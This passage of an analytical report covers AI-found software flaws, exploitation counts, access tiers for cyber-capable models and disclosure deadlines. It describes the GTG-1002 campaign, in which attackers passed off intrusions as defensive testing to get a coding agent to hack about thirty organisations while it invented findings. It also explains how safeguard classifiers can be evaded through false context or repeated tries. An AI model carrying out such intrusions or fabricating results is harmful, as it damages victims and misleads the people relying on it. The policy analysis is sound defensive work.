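The extra flaws still looked dangerous. A public system that scores how likely attackers are to use each flaw rated the 13 firms' flaws as dangerous as before. Published exploit code, much of it written by researchers to demonstrate a flaw, grew by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk thinks this suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If he is right, the result may not last, because AI could give attackers more capacity.

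The numbers are small, though. Mosk had to use the 26 large non-Chinese firms for the count of exploited flaws, because attackers had exploited only eight Chinese flaws within three months of publication. His standard errors allow for anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about 40% in the number exploited within three months. For N-days alone, the range is from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a tripling. He writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks, which is true of the three-month total but not of N-days, the attacks that extra disclosure would be most likely to cause.

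The count also covers only flaws published up to May, before the largest surge. Google's disclosures, for example, rose from an average of 267 a month in April and May to 671 a month from June to September.

Defenders may have found some flaws before attackers would have, which Mosk calls pre-emption. He points out that pre-emption should reduce the number of zero-days, but that number did not change. He argues that before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they would use between April and September, so a fall should come later. The 13 firms together also have only about four zero-days a month, too few for even a large fall to be obvious within half a year. The data are therefore compatible with pre-emption but do not demonstrate it. Nobody has yet measured how many of these flaws attackers would have rediscovered, to use Rescorla's term.

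The study covers when vendors release fixes but not when customers install them, so it cannot show whether organisations that are slow to install them became any safer.

### Exploitation across all software

Wider counts show attackers exploiting more flaws in 2026. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, presents data from the company's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers. The group recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. Monthly disclosures of all flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

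Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the rest of the exploited flaws were N-days, those rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6 and account for a little over half of the growth. This fits Google's view that attackers are mainly getting better at using published flaws, and the theory that AI helps them turn a fix into an exploit faster. But Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news article on the same data, that the researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers were using AI for this. Their figures do not show which tools attackers used.

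The security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger catalogue of exploited flaws and found a smaller change. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws first reported as exploited in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published CVEs grew by 45%. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%.

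On the other hand, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. This is weak evidence that attackers are working faster, because the median also depends on which flaws are in the catalogue. Of the 495 flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year. When many new flaws appear, the exploited ones tend to be younger, even if attackers take just as long to exploit each one. VulnCheck also found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in its figures for 2024 and 2025.

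None of this contradicts Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change. His method subtracts any change that the 13 firms shared with other large firms, so a general rise in attacks would largely cancel out. He also counted flaws published up to May, while Google's data run to August.

### Why the rates differ

Published estimates of how often attackers exploit a flaw differ by a factor of six, mostly because they answer different questions.

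| Source | Flaws counted in the total | What counts as exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All flaws disclosed from January to August 2026 | Attacks on those flaws that its threat group recorded | 0.23% |
| VulnCheck, all flaws | All CVEs published in the first half of 2026 | Any flaw with a first report of exploitation in that half-year, however old | 1.4% |
| VulnCheck, AI-found flaws | 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery | Any confirmed attack so far | 1.3% |
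| Mosk | Flaws of the 13 firms published before the launch | First evidence of an attack within a month of publication | 1.4% |

VulnCheck's rate for all flaws divides a count of exploited flaws that includes old ones by a total that includes only new ones. Counting only flaws that attackers exploited before publication or within a month of it leaves 191 of the 495 and lowers the rate to about 0.5%, which is still twice Google's figure. Differences in coverage probably explain much of the remaining gap. VulnCheck collects reports from many sources, 79 of which were first to report at least one of the 495 flaws, and a third of its exploited flaws are in systems for running websites, including many small add-ons. Google combines its own investigations with public reports that it considers reliable, and acknowledges that its count of zero-days may be incomplete. Mosk's rate is high because attackers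 concentrate on widely used products like those of the 13 firms.

The same problem affects the comparison between flaws found by AI and all others. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, and VulnCheck concludes that such flaws are no more likely to be attacked than the rest. But the 1.4% rate for all flaws includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years, and most AI-found flaws have had less time to be attacked. A fairer benchmark might be closer to 0.5% or 1%, which would mean AI-found flaws are attacked more often than average. With only 14 cases, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, a range too wide to show whether they are.

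There is some reason to expect a higher rate. Help Net Security reports that half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers say this is largely because research programmes tend to aim AI tools at sensitive systems. They also warn that public data undercount AI discoveries, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

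VulnCheck was also sceptical of Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview. It could trace only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic reported to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. VulnCheck called the risks "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though not imaginary. This is a fair judgement of the known damage up to the middle of 2026. It is a less reliable guide to how dangerous the unpublished flaws are, because attackers can't learn about them from a CVE and a catalogue of CVEs can't record their use.

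A defensive discovery can help attackers. An AI research agent made by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let a stranger run commands without logging in. According to Help Net Security, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups followed within a week. They stole data and installed malicious software. Nothing in the account shows that AI helped the attackers, and without the discovery they might have found the flaw later and used it in secret.

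### Attacks run with AI

The clearest evidence of attackers using AI comes from a campaign that predates Mythos Preview. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to break into organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Woodward and Rogoyski call the campaign the first publicly reported, largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory.

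The attackers wrapped the agent in software that broke the campaign into tasks, and told the model it was doing defensive security testing. The model then explored networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine, sorted the stolen data and wrote reports on its own work. People stepped in at only a few decision points. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

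The campaign targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, but only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated and invented findings, so the attackers had to check its results. Independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source. The analysts thought the campaign was novel for how the attackers coordinated the work and how much of it they could do at once.

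The estimate of 80 to 90% measures how much labour the AI saved, not how much damage the attacks did. Nobody knows how many of the thirty organisations the same group would have broken into without AI, so the case does not show that AI made its attacks more successful. It does show that a state-sponsored group found a commercial model useful enough to give it most of the work, months before the large jump in exploit-writing. The invented findings may matter less with newer models that test their guesses by running the code.

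Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-assisted campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates, default passwords and services left open to the internet. On this evidence, AI mainly lets attackers exploit more of the existing weaknesses. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which said in March 2026 that attacks by current models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. This helps only organisations that monitor their networks.

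By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. Google was promoting its AI defence product on the same page, so the claim needs support from individual cases. Developers' own agents have broken into systems, as OpenAI's did at the AI company Hugging Face in July. These intrusions are evidence of what the models can do, but no criminal or spy directed them.

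The spread of AI has given attackers new targets, whichever side gains more from automated bug-finding. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck found attackers had exploited in the first half of 2026, 28 were in AI products. In attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, intruders stole login details, probably for AI services, and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Attacks on AI software are easy to confuse with attacks by AI, but people could have carried out these attacks without AI.

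Catalogues of exploited flaws show that an attack happened, but rarely how the attacker found the flaw or wrote the exploit. Anthropic could estimate the AI's share of the work in GTG-1002 because the attackers used its service. An attacker who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a private machine leaves no such record with the developer. Public counts could therefore miss a real increase in AI-run attacks, and people could wrongly attribute an increase with other causes to AI.

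## Who should have access to the strongest cyber models?

Faster bug-finding helps defenders most while attackers lack the same tools. A developer can try to create this advantage by giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a cyber-capable model than everyone else, a policy known as differential access. The developer then has to decide who counts as a defender, how to check, and what everyone else may do with the model. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made quite different choices. By October both companies had settled on tiers of access, with stricter checks for more dangerous work.

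### From open release to no release

The most open choice is to publish a model for anyone to download. Every defender can then get it, including volunteers who maintain small software libraries and companies in countries where the developer does not sell. Researchers can build new tools on it without asking permission. Fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes, are an encouraging precedent. Carlini and colleagues recall the early worry that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws. They did, but they are now a standard part of defence.

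Once a developer publishes a model, it can't take the model back or see how people use it. People also need little skill to use a strong model. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to search overnight for flaws that would let them run code on somebody else's machine, and by morning they had a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, but they think attackers could gain more at first if developers release such models carelessly.

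A developer can keep the model on its own computers and sell access to the public, with safeguards that refuse dangerous requests. The developer can then watch for misuse and close accounts, but the safeguards will also refuse some legitimate work. Under managed access, the developer relaxes the safeguards for people it has checked. It might consider how well an organisation can protect its access and how many people depend on its software. The maker of a popular operating system does well on both counts, whereas a water company may be vital to a city but have only one person looking after its computers. Checking applicants takes time and staff, and large organisations with lawyers and certificates get through most easily.

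A developer may restrict its most dangerous models to a few chosen defenders. This limits misuse more than tiered access does, and it might suit a model that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. But if a hostile state builds a similar model or steals this one, everyone outside the chosen group will face it unprepared. The chosen organisations also become targets, because attackers could reach the model by breaking into one of them.

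A developer could run a model on defenders' behalf and give them only the results, such as a list of flaws or a report on a simulated attack. A small hospital would then need no AI expertise and would hold no password to the model that a thief could steal. But it would have to give the developer access to its systems, and if a government ran the service, the hospital might worry that officials would use the flaws rather than report them. A developer could also release nothing and offer no such service. No customer could then misuse the model, but the flaws it would have found would remain, and someone else's model could find them.

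The simple race between attackers and defenders allows a rough comparison of narrow and wide access. With the same starting rates as before, defenders close 65% of flaws in time if nobody has the faster model, 93% if only they have it, 52% if both sides have it and 13% if only attackers do. If a developer gives the model to firms whose software contains a tenth of all flaws, with a 2% risk that it leaks to attackers, defenders close 67% of all flaws in time on average. If the developer extends access to firms with half of all flaws and the risk rises to 10%, the average is 74%. Wider access gives the higher average until its leak risk passes about 26%.

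This calculation uses invented numbers and gives every flaw the same weight, however harmful it is. If a few firms write most of the software that people depend on, giving access to a short list of defenders can do much more good than calculated.

### A list of chosen defenders

Anthropic applied this reasoning in Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners it announced in April included makers of operating systems, cloud providers, security companies, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, though Anthropic did not name them. Partners could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without the source code, and run penetration tests.

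Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. The company's search of OpenBSD cost roughly $20,000, so the full $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 such searches.

Anthropic chose the members. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent the next two months lobbying for a place. On 2 June the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the main criterion: a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. SiliconANGLE's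 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access. Anthropic did not say in either announcement what it recorded about how members used the model.

The programme excluded nearly everyone else. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as it had admitted to the programme. It could not hand-pick that many, so it needed either a safe public version of the model or an application process.

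### One model under two names

Anthropic built both versions, and the public one was the harder problem. On 2 June the company wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber skills to the public, and knew of no other developer that did, because such safeguards would have to be both strong and precise. A week later it launched a public model, Fable 5. It seems to have managed this partly by accepting less precise safeguards. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be routed away from Fable 5.

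The later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model but differ in their safeguard classifiers, separate programs that detect and block risky requests or answers. In Fable, these block tasks such as writing exploits and penetration testing (a trial attack on a system with its owner's permission). According to Help Net Security, the safeguards also check for patterns of misuse across several requests. When Fable blocks a task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and has its own safeguards, so a blocked attacker should gain little beyond what was already commercially available.

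Cycode, a security company that has joined Anthropic's verification programme, distinguishes two kinds of blocked request. Work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, stays blocked for everyone. Work that is dangerous but has clear defensive uses, such as exploiting a flaw, is allowed for people Anthropic has verified.

Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic reviews applications, jointly with the US government for the top tier. An individual must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Firms that want to run trial attacks must also prove that this is their business. An established firm can, for example, cite a recent credit for finding a CVE. A small firm without such proof needs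 a year of registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference.

Many of the other conditions guard against theft of access rather than dishonest applicants. Even in the lowest tier, organisations must require a second proof of identity at login and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The upper tiers also require company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.

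Anthropic requires members to let it retain data to look for misuse, although organisations that already have an exemption from this for its strongest models can keep the exemption for internal work. A security firm needs separate approval to use its membership for clients, and even then the clients cannot prompt the model directly. Without these limits, one vetted firm could give any number of unvetted ones access to the model. Anthropic's rules for all its models also bar companies controlled from China or Russia.

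Some defenders can use Mythos without joining. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company also began offering the earlier Mythos 5 through security partners' products and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers and critical infrastructure. These arrangements come close to running the model on a defender's behalf, and they may reach more small organisations than any programme that requires an application.

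### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI first gave more people access than Anthropic did, but to weaker models. In February it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which, according to OpenAI's April announcement, checked individuals' identities automatically and gave a limited set of organisations models with fewer restrictions. In April it added further tiers, and approved users in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained further for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview the week before. Both companies feared misuse, but OpenAI responded by verifying more people rather than keeping its list short as Anthropic did.

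The programme, now called Daybreak, later gained two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Blue as a tier for defensive work and Daybreak Red as one for more advanced defence and offensive tasks. Daybreak customers were the first to get GPT-6 Astra when it arrived on 3 September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

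Blue members can use Astra, but with the same refusals as the public. Only Red members get fewer refusals on it. OpenAI applies the same rule to GPT-6.2 Astra and several other recent models. A Blue member must therefore choose between the strongest model with the public safeguards and a weaker one, such as GPT-6 Sol, that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue members. Red members need further approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

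Individuals need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is logging in). They cannot apply for Red. OpenAI asks organisations about their security skills and planned work, and considers whether they can improve security outside their own organisation. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Members are not exempt from data storage, and they may not give customers access or test systems without permission.

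| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised trial attacks, writing exploits | Proof of testing work, background checks, controlled devices |
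| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Trial attacks on systems such as power grids | As for Red Team Access, plus a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, checking fixes | Identity check and security key for individuals, review of organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised trial attacks, writing exploits, fewer refusals on Astra | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

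Both companies now give individuals access for ordinary defensive work and reserve exploit-writing for organisations. Anthropic has moved further from its original position. It is also transferring Glasswing's members to Specialized Access, so they will no longer have a separate status.

### Why a classifier cannot read intent

Suppose two people paste the same piece of code into a model and ask for an input that proves its flaw is exploitable. One maintains the program and wants to know how urgent the repair is, while the other wants to break into a company that uses it. If the requests are identical, a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike, so it must either block the maintainer's request or let the model help the attacker.

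More context can help distinguish defensive requests from malicious ones. A classifier can use the whole conversation, and a monitoring system can use the account's other requests. But attackers can supply false context, as the GTG-1002 group did by passing its campaign off as defensive testing. The main argument for tiered access is that identity checks add information the request does not contain. They show who is responsible for an account, though an employee can still misuse it and a thief can still take it over.

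Most of the requests a classifier blocks are likely to be legitimate, because most people who ask about security are not attackers. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 security requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It would block 95 dangerous requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that its safeguards are just as robust. Fewer blocks would benefit defenders if the safeguards are as robust as reported, but the number of blocks doesn't show whether they are. Suppose an update to the classifier in the example cuts the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks from 5% to 2%. If the classifier still stops 95 of the attackers' 100 requests, total blocks fall by 59%. If it now stops only 38,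 total blocks fall by 60%. The two updates would look almost the same in Anthropic's statistic, although the second lets through 62 dangerous requests instead of five.

The claim about robustness is Anthropic's own. To check it, outsiders would have to try equally hard to get dangerous help from both versions and compare how often they succeeded. Help Net Security reports that AISI, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR tested the underlying model before release. Those tests provide useful evidence about what the model can do, but not about how well the classifiers around it work.

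Attackers can also try again. If a classifier stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated blocks can reveal an attacker to anyone watching the account, which is why the companies want to keep records. Those records are sensitive because a defender's requests may describe unrepaired flaws in its own systems. To address this, Anthropic is testing automated monitoring with customers including Salesforce and Stripe that runs on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Customers without such an arrangement or an exemption must accept 30 days of storage.

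Verified users can still be refused. Anthropic warns that approved users may find allowed work blocked, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for Red members.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers had the clearest complaint about Glasswing. Large vendors pay outsiders bug bounties for valid reports of flaws, but Glasswing gave the vendors' own teams a much stronger model than the outsiders could use. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024 and did not work for the 13 firms with access. After the launch, those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other vendors outside China, and were no less likely to be active in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to code the model had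 not reached, and so probably spread some of its benefits to other software.

The absolute numbers are small. Among the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on the 13 firms' code, the drop was about one flaw per researcher every two years. Before the launch, they had averaged about one flaw each every four years in other non-Chinese vendors' code, so two and a half times as many is still only about one every 20 months. Their reports on the 13 firms' code had also been declining gradually during 2025, and access may not explain the whole drop. The study counts credits, so it does not show whether anyone's income fell.

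Outsiders still reported flaws in these firms' code, and the rise in their reports after the launch came mostly from people who had no credits in 2024. The established specialists may have lost ground both to these newcomers, some of whom were perhaps using public AI tools, and to the firms' own teams.

Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint by letting individual researchers apply for Mythos through Defense Access. They still cannot apply for the tier that covers developing exploits, though they may need an exploit to show how serious a flaw is. OpenAI has a similar rule. The companies' caution is understandable, since an organisation can supply background checks and controlled devices that a person working alone usually can't. One compromise would be to let a university or bug-bounty company vouch for individual researchers and supervise their work, though that organisation would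 then share the blame for any misuse.

Another criticism is that restricting these models achieves little, because public ones can find the same flaws. Anthropic conceded in its May update that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but said they could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as effectively as Mythos Preview. Customers using Claude Security with the public model Opus 4.7 had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. That comparison favours the restricted model, but the two searches may also have differed in effort.

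A result for Mythos 5.2 supports both sides. According to Anthropic, when an unnamed security firm tested other frontier models, they all missed the same one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found, but at least one of them had found each of the rest. If this is typical and attackers can use the other models freely, restricting Mythos keeps only a minority of its discoveries out of their reach. The gap between models was much wider for exploits, at least in the spring, when Mythos Preview often exploited the Firefox flaws and Opus 4.6 almost never did. The case for restricting exploit-writing is stronger than the case for restricting the search for flaws, and the new tiers largely reflect that difference.

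The hardest complaint to answer is that Anthropic decided who got access. Glasswing's members disclosed many more flaws once they had access, so its choice of members affected whose customers got safer software. Two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were launch partners, while nine others in Mosk's comparison group were not. Mosk likens the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, except that a private company imposed it. People who use those firms' routers and phones, many of them outside China and Russia, had no say in the decision.

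Limiting access, however, requires someone to choose who gets it. A government might choose with more legitimacy, but it would also have an interest in keeping some flaws secret for its own spies to use. Anthropic's criterion of how many people an attack could harm is reasonable for a private company. Its October rules also improve on the original list, because they specify what evidence applicants need, set target times for most decisions and let rejected applicants reapply after seven days. But Anthropic alone decides whether someone has broken its policies and should lose access, and neither company's rules allow an appeal to anyone outside the company.

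In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. Such a body could hear appeals and make the choice of members less dependent on one firm's commercial interests. For now, the US government, which helps review applications for the top tier, has more influence than any other outside party. Its involvement may reassure American applicants more than foreign ones, particularly since June, when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

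## How should flaws found by AI be disclosed when repairs cannot keep up?

Anyone who runs a strong model on other people's software soon has a list of flaws that only the software's owners can repair, and has to decide whom to tell and when. Security researchers argued about this long before AI. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) describes one school that tells the vendor privately first and another, called full disclosure, that gives everyone the details at once.

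Private reporting keeps the flaw from attackers who don't know of it, but a vendor under no pressure can leave it unrepaired for years. Full disclosure puts pressure on the vendor and lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature, but attackers learn of the flaw before a fix exists. A deadline is a compromise in which the finder keeps the flaw secret for a fixed period, giving the vendor time to repair it, but promises to publish afterwards to keep the vendor under pressure.

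Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days in widely used products, made 90 days the usual deadline for vendors to fix a flaw before its details are published. By 2020 the deadline was working well for the team. Security Magazine quotes the team's count that vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported on time. Willis (2021) then announced that the team would wait another 30 days before publishing technical details whenever a vendor met the deadline, so that users could install the fix. In November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and said that it would shorten the 90-day deadline.

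### How long should the secret last?

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat the deadline as a way to influence vendors. A body acting in the public interest sets a protected period before the flaw is disclosed, and the vendor, knowing its length, decides when to release a fix. Because a faster fix costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of the harm when attackers break into its customers' machines, it will usually take longer than is best for everyone if left alone. A shorter protected period makes delay more expensive for the vendor, but customers suffer if the vendor still misses the deadline.

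A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows what moves the best deadline. Suppose a repair that takes τ days costs $2 million divided by τ, so a 90-day repair costs $22,000 and a 30-day repair $67,000. Attackers who know the flaw do $10,000 of harm a day until the fix arrives, and everyone installs it at once. While the flaw is secret, attackers find it at a rate of r per day. The chance that they have it by day t is roughly rt, so the expected harm over the whole repair is about $10,000 × rτ²/2. The total of repair cost and harm is lowest at

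τ = (200/r)^(1/3).

If attackers would need ten years on average to find the flaw, this comes to 90 days. A vendor that bears an eighth of the harm and faces no deadline would take 180 days.

After publication, each day of delay costs that vendor $1,250, an eighth of $10,000. The vendor will speed up to meet any deadline of 40 days or more. Below 40 days, each further day saved costs it more than $1,250, so it prefers to be late. If the deadline were 30 days, the repair would still arrive on day 40. Every attacker would know the flaw for those ten extra days, at a cost of $100,000. The best deadline is therefore the best repair time or the shortest deadline the vendor will meet, whichever is longer.

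| Change from the starting point | Best repair time | Shortest deadline the vendor will meet | Best deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 40 days | 90 days |
| Attackers rediscover flaws 8 times faster | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Attackers rediscover flaws 27 times faster | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Repairs cost 8 times as much | 180 | 113 | 180 |
| Rediscovery 8 times faster and repairs 8 times as costly | 90 | 113 | 113 |

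The deadline should be shorter when flaws are rediscovered faster, though less than proportionally, and longer when repairs take more effort. If the rate of rediscovery and the effort of repair change by the same factor, the best repair time stays at 90 days. The deadline then has to be longer only if the factor is more than about five, because the vendor would no longer meet the old one. People who want shorter deadlines usually point to rediscovery, and their critics point to overloaded maintainers. Both are right about which way their concern should move the deadline, but they disagree about which change is larger.

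A threat to publish a flaw also works only on people who would lose something from publication and can work faster. A volunteer maintainer loses little money when strangers' machines are attacked. If maintainers bear a fiftieth of the harm instead of an eighth, the shortest deadline they will meet at the starting rates rises from 40 days to 100.

Releasing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models vendors, users and one hacker, and concludes that releasing an update can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for zero-days with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update mostly reveals something the hacker would never have found. This resembles Rescorla's condition on the chance of rediscovery. By making searching easier, AI strengthens the case for fixing and publishing, provided that users install the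 fix.

### Four old assumptions

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that the 90-day practice rests on four assumptions and that AI has undermined all of them. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes his cases.

The first assumption is that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it. In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asks how many others found it and kept quiet. If one finder in twenty keeps quiet, eleven reports imply a chance of a little over 40% that at least one person did.

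However, many people look for flaws in shop checkouts, and Anand chose this case because it was striking. Google's *Expanding Transparency* provides broader evidence, stating that the company's bug bounty programme received 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. If people draw at random from the same pool of flaws, duplicates grow with the square of the number of reports. Four times as many reports would then produce roughly this increase, and each flaw would be about four times as likely to have another finder, not 15 times. That is still a large change, and the best deadline depends on this likelihood. Anthropic also says it sees more rediscovery as models improve.

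Anand's second assumption is that others will take a long time to find the same flaw. A person who sorts incoming reports told him that once somebody uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports follow within days. This is one person's experience, but it makes sense if many people give similar models similar instructions.

The third is that the vendor has a comfortable head start. The best counterexample is Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found in spring 2026. Many organisations package Linux for their own users, so Kim agreed to a five-day embargo, a period of secrecy in which they could all prepare fixes. The embargo lasted a few hours because other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it. No Linux distribution had a fix ready when the details began to circulate, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

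Outsiders found the flaw themselves, so greater discretion among the Linux distributions would not have saved the embargo. A finder can reduce this danger by having a fix ready before telling a large group. Then, if the embargo breaks, only the packaging remains to be done. The Decoder's account does not establish that the outsiders used AI, and one failure in some of the most closely studied code in the world is weak evidence of how long a flaw in obscure software stays secret.

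The last assumption is that attackers need days or weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. Anand compared the code of React, a popular tool for building websites, before and after security updates. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes. He is an experienced competitor in hacking contests, so a novice might have taken longer. But Carlini and colleagues had already got Mythos Preview to write a Linux exploit from a published fix in under a day. Project Zero now plans as if the delay were zero, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

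Writing an exploit is only part of an attack, but attackers can carry out the rest quickly too. The security team Xint Code found another Linux flaw, Copy Fail, with a one-hour AI scan and published it a week before Dirty Frag. The flaw let an ordinary user take full control of a machine running almost any version of Linux released since 2017. Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers within days.

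The evidence is therefore strong that people can now quickly work out a flaw from its fix, and reasonably good that several people will find the same flaw in code that many are searching. The evidence is weakest for small and obscure projects, which are also the least able to meet a shorter deadline.

### From candidate to repair

In Anthropic's search of open-source software, repairs lagged behind discoveries. By 22 May 2026, the company had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Of the 1,752 that reviewers had checked, 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them.

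Maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 reported flaws, a rate of 14%. Only this last step follows a single group of flaws, so dividing the last number in the full sequence by the first, which gives 0.3%, is meaningless. Reviewers had not yet looked at 4,450 of the 6,202 serious candidates, and not all of the 530 reported flaws come from the 1,094 that reviewers confirmed. Anthropic sent some reports to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for them, and 175 of the flaws in those reports count as serious only on the model's own rating. The other 355 were reported after a check, and a further 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Together these make 1,182, more than the 1,094, perhaps because reviewers raised the severity of some flaws that the model had rated lower.

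Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard covering flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) sent its first figures to a mailing list for open-source security in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) gives the number of candidates that reviewers had confirmed. Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

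| Flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check (included in the row above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

In May Anthropic attributed the low number of repairs partly to timing, since most reports were well within the 90-day period. By November that explanation no longer applied to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, because at least 164 days had passed. Even if all 629 repairs had been for those flaws, only 39% of them would have been fixed.

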